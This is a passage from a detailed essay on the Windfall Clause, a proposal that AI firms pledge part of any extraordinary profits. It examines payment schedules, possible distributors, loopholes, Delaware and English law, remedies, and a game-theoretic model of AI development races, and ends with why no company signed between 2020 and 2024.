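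A company could also pay in shares, which would suit one with a high value and little cash. If a company with 900 million shares gives the distributor 100 million new ones, the distributor receives a tenth of every later dividend and the other owners receive less. To arrange this in advance, the company could give the distributor a contingent convertible bond when it signs the clause. The bond turns into shares only if profits reach windfall level. O'Keefe and colleagues recommended non-voting shares, partly to avoid the legal rules that apply when control of a company changes hands.

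They also hoped that payment in shares would address the worry that investors might prefer a rival that had promised nothing. A signatory could offer new investors preferred shares, which would be paid before the distributor's, and this would help it raise money. But a company that can keep issuing such shares can also reduce the distributor's portion to very little, much as OpenAI's growing caps could have used up the nonprofit's residual. The contract would need to limit how many preferred shares the company could issue.

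The cap variant is closer to OpenAI's model. Each share could pay out only a fixed total in dividends, and everything beyond that would go to the distributor. The cap targets the few individuals who would otherwise become extraordinarily rich, whereas the brackets apply to the whole company, including any pension funds among its owners. O'Keefe and colleagues saw that the cap would create a class of shareholders who could never receive another dividend. The price of such a share on a stock exchange would fall towards zero as its payouts approached the limit, and once they reached it, its owners would have little reason to care how the company did.

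The most questionable variant would set a lower obligation for firms that looked more likely to earn a windfall when they signed, to offset their higher expected cost. This might persuade a front-runner to sign, but it would give the lowest obligation to the company most likely to have to pay. A final variant would adjust the obligation for the tax a signatory pays, but O'Keefe and colleagues left this aside as too complex.

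### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues offered no full plan for distribution. They named four requirements instead: effectiveness, accountability, legitimacy and firm buy-in.

Effectiveness could mean doing the most good per dollar, or it could mean repairing the particular harms of AI, such as lost jobs. *The Windfall Clause* left open whether to divide the money by country or by person, and whether poorer countries should get more of it or get it sooner. For accountability, it suggested written reasons for major decisions, approval of every payment by at least two people, rewards for whistleblowers, and fiduciary duties enforceable in court. Legitimacy requires that people everywhere have some say, for example by electing some of the decision-makers or by having the right to sue them. To win over firms, a distributor might celebrate their commitment publicly or give them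 some influence over spending. Giving firms influence conflicts with accountability, because one purpose of the Clause is to limit powerful companies' control over where the money goes.

An appendix sketches three possible distributors. One, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would be a grant-making body run by experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would fund only highly cost-effective projects. Its managers would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own. The fund could limit what any one country received, so that a government would gain little by corrupting a single manager. It would also give an outside party a contractual right to monitor and sue its managers. O'Keefe and colleagues took this idea from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who pointed out that usually only state attorneys general can sue the managers of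 an American charity, and that they have little incentive to do so.

The second body, the Windfall Trust, would have every living person, or every living adult, as an equal beneficiary. It could pay out money or invest it for future generations, and its trustees would owe everyone the ordinary duties of a trustee. Setting up several trusts in different countries would protect the money from seizure by any one government. The trust might also buy the successful firm or some of its assets, which would return part of the money to the firm's investors, and O'Keefe and colleagues saw this as an attraction for firms. Such a purchase would be acceptable only if the trust paid a fair price, because overpaying would give the owners back money they had promised to give away.

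The AI for Good Fund would use AI to pursue the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. An oversight body of governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives would divide the money among specialised teams, called pods, for fields such as health, the environment and infrastructure. The signatory could supply AI services instead of cash if a pod asked for them. Because serving an extra user costs so little, a firm that could deduct its services at list price might meet a large obligation at almost no cost. Valuing the services at what they cost the firm to provide would prevent this.

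Choosing between the first two bodies means choosing between effectiveness and equality. If a firm paid $264 billion in 2026, as in the first worked case, an equal division would give each person about $32. That is more than ten days' income for someone who lives on $3 a day, but it would hardly matter to most people in rich countries. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that malaria prevention and deworming do more good per dollar than cash. The fund would therefore probably do more good, but the trust would be easier to defend to people who had not chosen the experts. O'Keefe and colleagues also mentioned a compromise in which every country would be guaranteed a set amount, possibly in proportion to its population, and the experts would allocate the rest.

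### Whether a firm could avoid paying

With trillions of dollars at stake, a signatory would have a strong incentive to look for loopholes. O'Keefe and colleagues answered three objections and accepted that other loopholes probably remained.

A company might book its windfall in a subsidiary, parent or sister company that had not signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide. American companies could delay US tax on foreign earnings by keeping the money abroad, but the Clause need not contain such an exception. This approach works well for companies under one parent, but less well if the signatory moves its best technology into a new company, keeps 49% of the shares and gives the rest to its own shareholders. The same people would then own the windfall, but most of it would no longer appear in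 the signatory's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that such manoeuvres might break the law on fraudulent transfers or the duty to perform contracts in good faith. The distributor would have to prove this in court, so it would be safer for the contract to explicitly cover such new companies.

The weakest of the three objections is that a firm might pay its windfall out to shareholders before the distributor could collect. The schedule applies to profits, and paying a dividend does not reduce profits. In addition, a company may pay dividends only out of the surplus left after allowing for its debts, which would include a binding obligation under the Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that the reply to this objection fails if the promise is not legally binding.

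Finally, a signatory might sell its AI to a company that had not signed. *The Windfall Clause* argues that the sale price would count as profit, so the owners would gain nothing by accepting less than the technology was worth. The proposed payment schedule strengthens this argument. A firm that earned $2.5 trillion a year would owe about 10% annually, but if it sold the technology for $25 trillion, all the profit would fall in one year and it would owe 34%.

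The reply holds only once the technology's value is known. In an invented example, a research project has a 1% chance of earning a single profit of $5 trillion and is otherwise worthless. The project is worth $50 billion to a buyer that has not signed, but only about $42 billion to the signatory, which would owe $759 billion if the project succeeded. Both companies gain from a sale at any price in between. If the signatory's other profits are small, its total stays below the $126 billion threshold and the distributor gets nothing. The contract could close this early-sale loophole by requiring the buyer of any important AI technology to sign as well, though this would lower the price a signatory could get.

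Companies could also reduce their profits by spending more. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories to be able to reinvest sensibly without a penalty, and left the accounting rules for later. At a rate of 20%, every dollar a firm wastes to avoid the Clause still costs its owners 80 cents, so they would lose money on pure waste. But they might benefit from generous salaries for employees who are also shareholders, or from research the firm would otherwise consider slightly too expensive.

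A firm could save more by shifting profits between years. If it earned 0.5% of GWP in one year and 1.5% in the next, it would owe about $143 billion in total at 2026 values. If it shifted profits so that it earned exactly 1% in each year, it would owe only $23 billion. Calculating the obligation on average profits over several years would remove most of this advantage and be fairer to firms whose profits vary for ordinary reasons.

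Better drafting cannot stop a firm from knowingly refusing to pay what it owes. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that the Clause probably could not solve this problem alone.

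## What signing would cost, and whether it would be lawful and enforceable

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that signing the Clause in 2019 would have cost a firm about $649 million in expectation. Their argument that directors could lawfully sign it depends on that cost being small.

### The present cost of a distant promise

The estimate starts from the second worked case, in which a signatory earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488.12 billion under the windfall function. O’Keefe and colleagues assumed that the firm would then owe the same sum every year for ever. They gave it a 1% chance of reaching such profits, which they called optimistic, and assumed that otherwise it would owe nothing. They discounted the payments, which would begin in 41 years, at 10% a year, roughly the return that investors in internet software companies expect. In 2010 dollars, the sum is:

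$488.12 billion × (0.9^41 + 0.9^42 + 0.9^43 + …) = $64.934 billion

1% of $64.934 billion = $649 million

The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $446.7 million in cash, or $414 million in 2010 dollars. Signing the Clause would have cost $649 million, about 60% more. This comparison overstates the relative cost of signing, because Gilead gave that much in a single year, while the $649 million covers the whole commitment.

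The arithmetic, by contrast, understates the cost. A dollar invested at 10% grows to $1.10 in a year, so discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.1 for each year of delay. The calculation multiplies by 0.9 instead, which amounts to a rate of 11.1%. The difference compounds over 41 years, and the standard method gives a cost of $1.08 billion. Adjusting for inflation raises the figure again, because the returns investors expect normally include inflation, while the payments here are in constant 2010 dollars. If inflation runs at 2%, the matching discount rate is just under 8% and the cost is about $3 billion.

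A large technology company could still absorb that. The date and the probability matter far more.

| Years until payments begin | Chance of windfall | Cost, multiplying by 0.9 | Cost, dividing by 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1% | $649 million | $1.08 billion |
| 20 | 1% | $5.9 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 10 | 1% | $17 billion | $21 billion |
| 10 | 10% | $170 billion | $207 billion |

The first estimate equals 0.4% of Alphabet's current annual operating income. The $17 billion estimate equals just over 10%, and the $170 billion estimate exceeds all of it, even before adjusting for inflation since 2010. The 2060 date comes from a survey published in 2018, so the shorter horizons are no longer far-fetched.

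In every row, the firm gives up about 10% of its expected windfall. If a start-up's entire value lies in its chance of a windfall, signing would therefore cost it about a tenth of that value, no matter how far off the windfall is.

### Whether directors may sign

More large American corporations are incorporated in Delaware than in any other state. Delaware law lets them donate "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes", but directors must use this power in the company's interest. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess directors who had no personal stake in a decision, informed themselves properly and rationally believed that it would benefit the company, even if the benefit was uncertain or intangible.

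O'Keefe and colleagues expected a signatory to gain public goodwill, recruit more easily, and face less risk of heavy taxation or nationalisation. They cited a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. That is a correlation, and an AI company could hardly cut salaries by a third after signing a pledge. But the business judgment rule requires only that directors rationally believe signing would benefit the company. The timing supports such a belief, since goodwill could begin at once while the payments might be decades away.

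Companies cannot always buy protection from political backlash. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government of the Belgian Congo 100 million francs for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

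Delaware courts also require corporate gifts to be reasonable, and they use the limit on tax deductions as a "helpful guide". A corporation can deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income for the year. The one relevant Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues found, *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990), suggests that the guide is loose. Occidental Petroleum had agreed to fund a museum for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer, and shareholders sued. The parties disagreed about whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or between 15% and 17%. The court did not decide which figure was right, but it called the gift "within the range of reasonableness" and approved a settlement that included it. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision.

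If a company can lawfully fund a museum for its chief executive's own pictures, it should be able to fund a program that benefits humanity. But the court in the museum case approved a settlement, which is weaker precedent than a ruling on the gift after a full trial. The other precedents also offer limited support. O'Keefe and colleagues listed only six modern cases, and although no American court struck down a company's philanthropy in any of them, two were friendly suits, in which both sides wanted the same ruling.

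The 10% guide favors the Clause more than its proponents claimed. A payment of $488 billion on profits of $5 trillion is slightly less than 10%, though they worried that a payment might look excessive in hindsight. Under their schedule, a firm would pay more than 10% of its profits only if it earned more than 1.9% of gross world product, or about $2.4 trillion in 2026. A firm earning 10% of gross world product would pay 18% of its profits, just above the highest valuation of Occidental's gift.

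O'Keefe and colleagues relied instead on the argument that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, whatever the firm later pays. They cited *In re Tyson Foods* (2007), a case about benefits that the company had promised to pay a consultant's wife after his death. The Delaware court wrote that the relevant cost was the risk Tyson took on when it made the contract.

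The main analogy in "The Windfall Clause" is with share options. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the right to buy 120 million shares at six cents each. Investors had valued the whole company at only $100 million earlier that year. The shares were worth $7.2 million in total on the day of the grant, so the options were worth at most that much, because an option to buy a share is never worth more than the share. Zuckerberg used the options in 2012 and 2013 and gained more than $5.3 billion before tax.

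The analogy also shows that signing is a cheap bet only while a windfall is unlikely or far off. If Facebook had waited until 2012 to grant the same right at the same price, it would have given away about $4 billion. Likewise, O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that signing the Clause could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent. Directors can sign most safely when they least expect to pay, so a signature is mild evidence that a firm's board thinks a windfall unlikely.

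The argument also fits some companies better than others. A loss-making start-up has no taxable income, so 10% of taxable income is no guide for it. A public benefit corporation can justify the promise by its stated purpose, so it has less need to show that the promise would cost little. At any company, directors should not take a salary from the distributor, because they would then lose the protection of the business judgment rule.

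The legal obstacles differ outside America. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that Chinese company law tells companies to "bear social responsibilities", which supports allowing the Clause even though nobody can enforce that provision. John Bridge, then a law student, examined English law in a series of posts on the EA Forum. In *England & Wales & Windfalls* (2022) he saw no problem with directors' duties but a slight one with competition law. If many AI firms signed and loudly urged their rivals to follow, the regulator might see an informal understanding to compete less hard. The agreements would then be void, and the firms could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Bridge thought this unlikely but advised signatories to avoid publicity. That advice conflicts with the Delaware argument, which relies on publicity to earn the goodwill that justifies the cost.

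### Whether the promise would bind the firm

In American law a promise to make a gift is usually not a contract, because each side must give something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The distributor could provide this consideration by agreeing to publicise the firm's generosity or to set up programmes for spending the money. The two sides need not exchange equal value.

Even without consideration, a court may enforce a promise under the doctrine of promissory estoppel if someone has reasonably relied on it and breaking it would cause injustice. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, charitable subscriptions (promises to donate) are binding even without proof that the charity relied on them. In one of its illustrations, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two. The donor's estate must pay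 the rest because the university has continued its fund-raising campaign.

California and New York still require the charity to have acted in reliance on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that creating a distributor, or persuading other firms to sign, would be enough. The small payments due before profits reach the windfall level would also help, as evidence that the firm meant to bind itself.

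A footnote in *The Windfall Clause* raises a more serious difficulty. When a court enforces a promise because a charity relied on it, the court may award only what the charity lost by doing so. If the charity distributing the windfall had spent $5 million on preparations when the firm refused to pay $488 billion, a court that took this approach would award $5 million. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that courts often enforce the full promise, as in a 1902 California case in which the promisee had spent about $1,500 and recovered $2,000. That award was about a third more than the promisee had spent, whereas $488 billion would be nearly 100,000 times what the charity had spent. The charity would be much safer with an ordinary contract in which it gave something real in return.

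Shareholders might also seek an injunction, a court order forbidding the firm to make the payments. They would have to show that the payments breached the directors' duties, that shareholders would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness favoured the injunction. Losing money is not normally irreparable, because it can be repaid, but a 1964 Delaware ruling suggests that a threatened breach of fiduciary duty automatically counts as irreparable harm. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore rely mainly on fairness. Delaware judges are very reluctant to take contractual rights away from an innocent third party. In a 2012 case over the sale of the energy company El Paso, the judge thought that the shareholders would probably win on the merits and would suffer irreparable harm. He still refused the injunction because the buyer, Kinder Morgan, had never agreed to the altered deal they wanted.

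This precedent helps the distributor less than it might seem, because Kinder Morgan was paying for what it had bargained for, and fairness traditionally favours a buyer who has paid in good faith. A distributor that had given the firm little more than publicity would look more like the recipient of a gift.

The time limit on lawsuits gives the payments better protection. Delaware courts normally allow three years for a claim that directors have breached their duty. In *Kahn v. Seaboard* (1993), shareholders challenged a ten-year ship-hire contract four years after the company signed it. They argued that each payment was a fresh wrong, but the judge held that any wrong had occurred when the contract was signed. If a court treated the Clause the same way, shareholders would normally have to sue within three years of the signing, when the promise looked cheapest, and would lose that right long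 before a distant windfall arrived.

### What a court could order

These rules protect the payments from shareholders, but the distributor also needs protection from the firm. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* (2022), Bridge asked what an English court would order if a signatory broke its promise. The central difficulty he found is real, although he shelved the project in 2023 and warned that he might have made mistakes.

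Bridge expected no trouble in proving the loss if a firm broke its promise after the windfall, because the accounts would show the profit and the windfall function would give the sum due. He was mostly concerned with a firm that broke the contract earlier, for example by selling its most promising technology to a company that had not signed.

The usual remedy is damages, which should put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. When a loss depends on future events, an English court estimates the chances, but it ignores any chance that is only "remote speculation". Suppose the firm sells its technology ten years before a windfall that has a 10% chance. On the earlier figures, the distributor has lost a chance worth $170 billion. It would have to prove this loss, with most of the evidence in the firm's own records. The judge might also find the idea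 of a windfall outlandish, and would award nothing for it if it seemed too speculative.

The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. English courts use this remedy mainly where money is no substitute, as with a particular piece of land, so they are unlikely to grant it for a promise to pay money. They also refuse it to a party that gave no consideration, or where it would force the firm to break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith. A court can ignore a sham company set up to avoid the obligation. It can sometimes undo a sale of the technology meant to keep assets from creditors, but only if the buyer paid significantly less than the technology was worth. Proving the technology's worth would again require showing that a windfall was likely.

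Bridge suggested several ways to strengthen the contract, and his post on English law added the last one in the table.

| Repair | How it would help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen in advance set the damages | Takes the valuation away from sceptical judges | The firm would want sceptics on the panel and would know more than they did |
| Both parties agree that a windfall is not "remote speculation" | Stops the firm from arguing that the loss is too uncertain | A court might strike it out as a penalty |
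| The distributor gives something in return | Makes specific performance possible | The judge can still refuse it |
| The contract names specific performance as the main remedy | Might sway an undecided judge | English judges resist limits on their discretion |
| The firm promises a unique class of shares | Money cannot replace them, so a judge is more likely to order the firm to hand them over | Existing shareholders may have to approve the new class |
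| The firm gives notice before it transfers technology | Allows the distributor to seek an injunction in time | The firm could transfer it secretly |

In Delaware, directors would defend signing the Clause by saying that a windfall was very unlikely. Bridge's draft wording would weaken that defense, because it has the firm agree that it is "realistic and reasonable to expect" profits large enough to trigger the Clause. This helps the distributor, which needs a court to take the chance of a windfall seriously, but a shareholder could quote it as proof that the directors had given away something valuable.

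Paying in shares avoids much of this conflict, because a judge could order the firm to issue them without first estimating future profits. This would work best if the firm issued the shares at signing, though it would then bear a visible cost immediately.

English law also offers less protection against a firm that keeps to the letter of the Clause while defeating its purpose. American law implies a duty of good faith into every contract, which would help in such a case, but Bridge found that English courts rarely imply one. The Court of Appeal had considered an express good-faith clause only once in the previous decade, and it had read the clause narrowly. A British firm could choose American law for its contract, or the contract could list the forbidden manoeuvres.

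### Whether a powerful firm would pay anyway

Even a strong claim might not remove the temptation to default, because a firm that refuses to pay has to pay only if it loses in court. Bridge chose not to give probabilities in the series, so the one used here is invented. If the distributor had a 90% chance of winning the full $264 billion that the firm owes for a single year, and the case cost the firm $1 billion, refusing would cost the firm $239 billion on average, $25 billion less than paying. The contract could add a charge for refusing to pay, but an English court would strike it down if it were out of all proportion to the distributor's legitimate interest.

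The same calculation would give any debtor with an arguable defence a reason not to pay, but most companies pay what they owe, partly because they will need lenders and suppliers again. A firm that earned 2% of gross world product would need them less, though it would still need staff and customers. Bridge acknowledged that he had left out goodwill and the consciences of the people in charge.

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike put the temptation to escape the Clause much higher in a 2020 critique, which appears on the EA Forum as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He argued that a firm with profits of $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid the Clause for that year alone. His figure fits Bostrom's ceiling of $1 trillion. Under the 2020 schedule, the same firm would owe about $2 trillion at 2026 values, still far more than anyone could spend on a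 lawsuit.

A single distributor would have just as much reason to fight for the money. If the Clause instead gave billions of people a small claim each, hardly any would find it worth suing alone. State attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose, but enforcing a private contract is mainly up to the other party.

All of this assumes that the courts still work. In the case behind the cost estimate, the firm's profits would roughly equal the 2019 US federal budget, and its payment would be about a tenth of that budget. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that such a firm would be among the most powerful agents in the world. It might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers, or simply defeat every legal challenge. They thought the Clause would reduce this danger only mildly, by taking some of the firm's wealth.

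*The Windfall Clause* proposed choosing courts with wide reach and reliable enforcement, giving the distributor an ownership stake, and making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees. These measures would help against a firm that still obeyed court orders. The paper also suggested giving the distributor access to any AI that might give the firm an advantage in court, but a firm that had decided not to pay would be unlikely to give the distributor its best system. A government would have to enforce the court's order, and it might prefer to tax the money for its own citizens rather than let hundreds of billions of dollars go abroad.

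## Whether a shared pledge would slow a race between developers

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Clause to share wealth, but it might also make AI development safer. When several companies race to build the same powerful system and the first to finish will take nearly the whole prize, each has a reason to skip safety work that would slow it down. If they all promise to share the prize, each has less to gain from winning and so less reason to skip that work. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modeled this mathematically in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and found that firms could gain from joining even if the pledge took the entire windfall.

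### The race without a pledge

Their starting point was an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which works as follows:

1. Each firm has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
2. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
3. A firm's score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score builds the system first.
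4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If it fails, the disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

A successful winner gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. A loser's payoff when a rival succeeds depends on enmity, which measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's success is half as bad as a disaster, so the loser gets 0.5.

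Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *g*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The follower therefore stays behind as long as:

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *g*, which means *s* ≤ *g*/*e*

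The leader chooses a safety level of *g*/*e*, the gap divided by the enmity, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. The risk of disaster is therefore highest when the gap is small and the enmity is high. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster.

Bova and colleagues use a main example with two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, which they considered neither especially safe nor especially dangerous. Their equations give a disaster risk of 22.9% and an expected payoff of 0.578 for each firm, averaged over all possible capabilities. In 56% of races, the leader is far enough ahead to be fully safe.

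Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when firms know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the same example, the risk is zero if no firm knows any capability, even its own, 19% if each firm knows only its own, and 23% if every firm knows them all. A firm that discovers a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut safety, whereas a firm that knows nothing can improve its odds of winning only slightly by doing so.

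### What the pledge changes

Bova and colleagues added two quantities to this model. The pledged windfall, *p*, is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, *d*, measures how bad it is for a firm when the money goes to the pledge's causes, on the same scale as enmity between firms. At 0, a donated dollar is as good as a dollar the firm keeps, and at 1, the donation is as bad as a disaster. The value of *d* depends on who distributes the money and what they spend it on.

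The payoffs become:

- Winner: *s* × [(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *d*)]
- Loser: *s* × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) + *p*(1 − *d*)]

The donated part is worth the same to both firms, so only the part the winner keeps makes winning better than losing. The firms behave as if their enmity had fallen to:

*e*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pd*)

With a donation enmity of 0.3 and a pledge of half the windfall, the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.29. The leader with a gap of 0.3, which ran a 40% risk before, can now adopt full safety. The next table shows averages over all races in the two-firm example, with the same donation enmity.

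| Share of windfall pledged | Disaster risk | Expected payoff for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 10% | 21.4% | 0.586 |
| 50% | 14.0% | 0.624 |
| 80% | 6.4% | 0.664 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.700 |

Both firms do better as the pledge grows, because the gain in safety outweighs the money they give up. But the 2020 schedule would take only about 10% of profits from a firm earning 2% of gross world product, and at that level the pledge barely reduces the risk. Bostrom's clause would take 80% from a firm earning $5 trillion, so it would reduce the risk much more.

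Under a full pledge, shown in the last row, the winner gets no more than the loser, which removes any reason to cut corners but also any reason to spend billions on building the system. The model leaves out the second effect because its firms start with a given capability and pay nothing to enter the race.

### When firms would join, and whether they would stay

Bova and colleagues reported that firms gain from joining under a wide range of conditions. In the two-firm example, a full pledge benefits both firms if donation enmity is below 0.42, which is 1 minus the 0.578 they expect without the pledge. The firms don't have to value the donations as highly as their own profits, but they must somewhat prefer them to a rival's victory.

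This result holds however unlikely a windfall is. But it assumes that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. If the race carried no danger, each firm in the example would expect 0.75 without a pledge and 0.70 with a full one, so neither would join. Managers who wrongly believed the race was safe would make the same calculation. A company might also earn a windfall by selling chips or office software, without taking the risk described in the model.

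Firms must also expect their rivals to join and to pay. To encourage firms to join, Bova and colleagues proposed an assurance contract, a promise that takes effect only once every competitor has made it. This way, no firm has to give away its prize while a rival keeps its own, but a single refusal leaves the whole industry without a pledge. The model assumes that the winner honours its promise, so it does not solve the problem of payment.

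Bova and colleagues also found that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. The danger rises with enmity, the number of competitors, and the importance of risk-taking relative to skill. With five firms instead of two, the disaster risk is 45% and each firm expects a payoff of only 0.33. A full pledge is then worthwhile at any donation enmity below 0.67, so firms would join even if they would rather see a rival win than fund the pledge's causes. The pledge looks attractive here because the alternative is so bad, so this result also depends on managers recognising the danger. They advised policymakers not to make a race more dangerous in the hope of getting more firms to sign.

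The third finding, that firms rarely wish to withdraw once they learn each other's capabilities, is less secure. Bova and colleagues compared an early pledge, signed before anyone knows who is ahead, with a late one, signed once everyone knows. For the late pledge, they calculated the highest donation enmity at which the leader would still accept some pledge strong enough to guarantee full safety. This threshold averages 0.59 in the two-firm example, compared with 0.42 for the early pledge. They concluded that firms that had signed early would want to stay.

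That average includes leaders who are already fully safe. Bova and colleagues acknowledged that such a leader gains nothing from a pledge, yet their formula still gives it a limit of 0.5. The comparison also tests whether the leader would accept some late pledge, whereas early signatories are already bound by a particular one. Suppose both firms have signed a full pledge with a donation enmity of 0.3. The leader gets 0.70 if it stays in the pledge, so it would prefer no pledge whenever its safety level without one would exceed 0.7, which happens in 68% of races.

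Withdrawal would do little harm to safety in this example. If leaders could cancel the pledge whenever they liked, the disaster risk would be about 2%, still far below 23%, because most of the leaders who withdrew would be far enough ahead to be careful anyway. Withdrawal would affect donations much more, since the pledge would remain in force in only 32% of races. Some of the leaders who stayed would also want to renegotiate. For a leader with a gap of 0.3, a pledge of 49% is enough to guarantee full safety, and it raises the leader's payoff from 0.70 to 0.85.

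### If the winner's chief executive directs the donations

The model assumes that winner and loser place the same value on the donations. In the EA Forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks (2023) argued that this assumption would be false if the winner's chief executive chose where the money went. A founder who owns 10% of a company can freely spend about 10% of its profits. If a pledge takes half the profits and the founder directs the donations, the founder has 5% to spend freely and 50% to give away. Larks thought that for a very rich person with political interests, a huge philanthropic account would be roughly as good as personal wealth.

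The argument works even if the founder values such an account much less than that. For every dollar the pledge takes, a founder with a 10% stake loses ten cents and gains control of a dollar of donations. The founder comes out ahead if directing that dollar is worth more to them than keeping ten cents. For a hired chief executive with a 1% stake, the break-even point is one cent. The size of the pledge doesn't affect this calculation, so the objection also applies to the modest 2020 schedule.

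Rivals would see the same account as a threat. Larks pointed out that technology executives often disagree about politics, and that losing to an opponent with trillions of dollars to give away is worse than losing to a company with ordinary shareholders. Losing executives might also own some of the winner's shares, and the pledge would reduce the profits they received as consolation.

The race model can represent this by assuming that the winner values the donations as highly as its own profits, while the loser finds them 80% as bad as a disaster (an invented figure). In the two-firm example, pledging half the windfall then raises the effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.65 and the disaster risk from 23% to 29%.

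The commenter Ben West pointed out under the post that all three distributors sketched in the 2020 proposal were outside the firm. Larks replied that the objection was aimed at how companies would carry out such a pledge in practice. Larks knew of no firm that had set up a legally binding trust for the purpose, and expected managers to have great freedom in designing one. The objection is therefore much stronger against a vague promise to benefit humanity than against the full proposal.

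Larks also suggested the best remedy, which is to fix the same beneficiaries for every firm in advance. Equal cash payments to everyone, which the Windfall Trust could make, would do this most completely because nobody would have to choose causes. A single expert fund could also work if no signatory appointed its managers. Separate trusts for each firm would not work, even if independent, because rivals could still object to each other's causes.

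Several of the other safeguards in the 2020 report, such as written reasons for decisions and fiduciary duties, make it harder to steal the money but do not stop a chief executive from favouring one lawful cause over another. Larks expected board oversight to have the same weakness, since a board might forbid spending on yachts but would probably leave the choice between charities to management. Letting firms influence the spending, to win their support, would bring back part of the problem.

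Pledging profits to a common beneficiary reduces firms' incentive to race even if they care little about that beneficiary, but they will sign the pledge voluntarily only if they like the beneficiary well enough. Paying the investors of all AI companies would appeal to firms more than paying everyone on Earth, though Larks thought that paying the investors would probably violate antitrust law.

### If investors prefer firms that have not signed

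AI developers need outside capital, and investors may prefer a company that has not promised to give away part of its windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that, if the most public-spirited firms were also the most likely to sign, the pledge could help a less responsible rival win.

The handicap grows with the size of the pledge. Suppose a start-up's whole value lies in its chance of a windfall, and an investor would want 10% of the company for a given sum. If the start-up had pledged a tenth of the windfall, the investor would want about 11%, which is a tolerable difference. If it had pledged everything, as in the safest version of the race model, no stake would be large enough. The pledges that most improve safety in the model would therefore make it hardest for a start-up to raise money.

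O'Keefe and colleagues relied on paying in shares, and on giving new investors preferred shares, to remove this handicap. But paying in shares does not by itself make the pledge cheaper. Issuing $264 billion of new shares to the distributor takes as much value from a company's other owners as paying $264 billion in cash. Preferred shareholders are paid first, but that helps them mainly when a company cannot pay everyone, and a company in that position would owe nothing under the Clause.

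New investors avoid the cost of the pledge only if their shares are exempt, and then someone else bears it. Suppose new investors own 60% of a company that has pledged 10% of its profits. If the distributor still receives the full 10%, the older owners' share of the profits falls from 40% to 30%. If the pledge applies only to the older owners' part, the distributor receives just 4% of the profits, and less after each new round of investment.

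An assurance contract would bind all existing developers or none, so investors could not play them off against each other. But investors could back a new company that refused to sign, and its arrival would suspend the pledge for everyone else. O'Keefe and colleagues called for careful economic analysis of these incentives and accepted that the Clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably made them worse.

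## Why no firm signed, 2020–2024

In May 2020, three months after the full report appeared, a user of the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether any major AI company would commit to a windfall clause by 2025. The question, *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020), attracted 121 forecasters, who by the end put the chance of a commitment at 1%. The site settled the question as "No" on February 1, 2025.

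No developer is publicly known to have drafted its own clause in those years, or even to have replied to the proposal. No company gave its reasons, so every explanation of why none signed is an inference.

### What is on record

OpenAI knew about the Clause. It had helped pay for the report, and O'Keefe listed an OpenAI email address as his contact in it. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that he and his colleagues had "informally pitched this at a few places" and had met "generally positive reactions", but had done nothing formal. The Centre for the Governance of AI intended to make the Clause a "flagship policy investigation", working with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, but this led to no contract or signatory.

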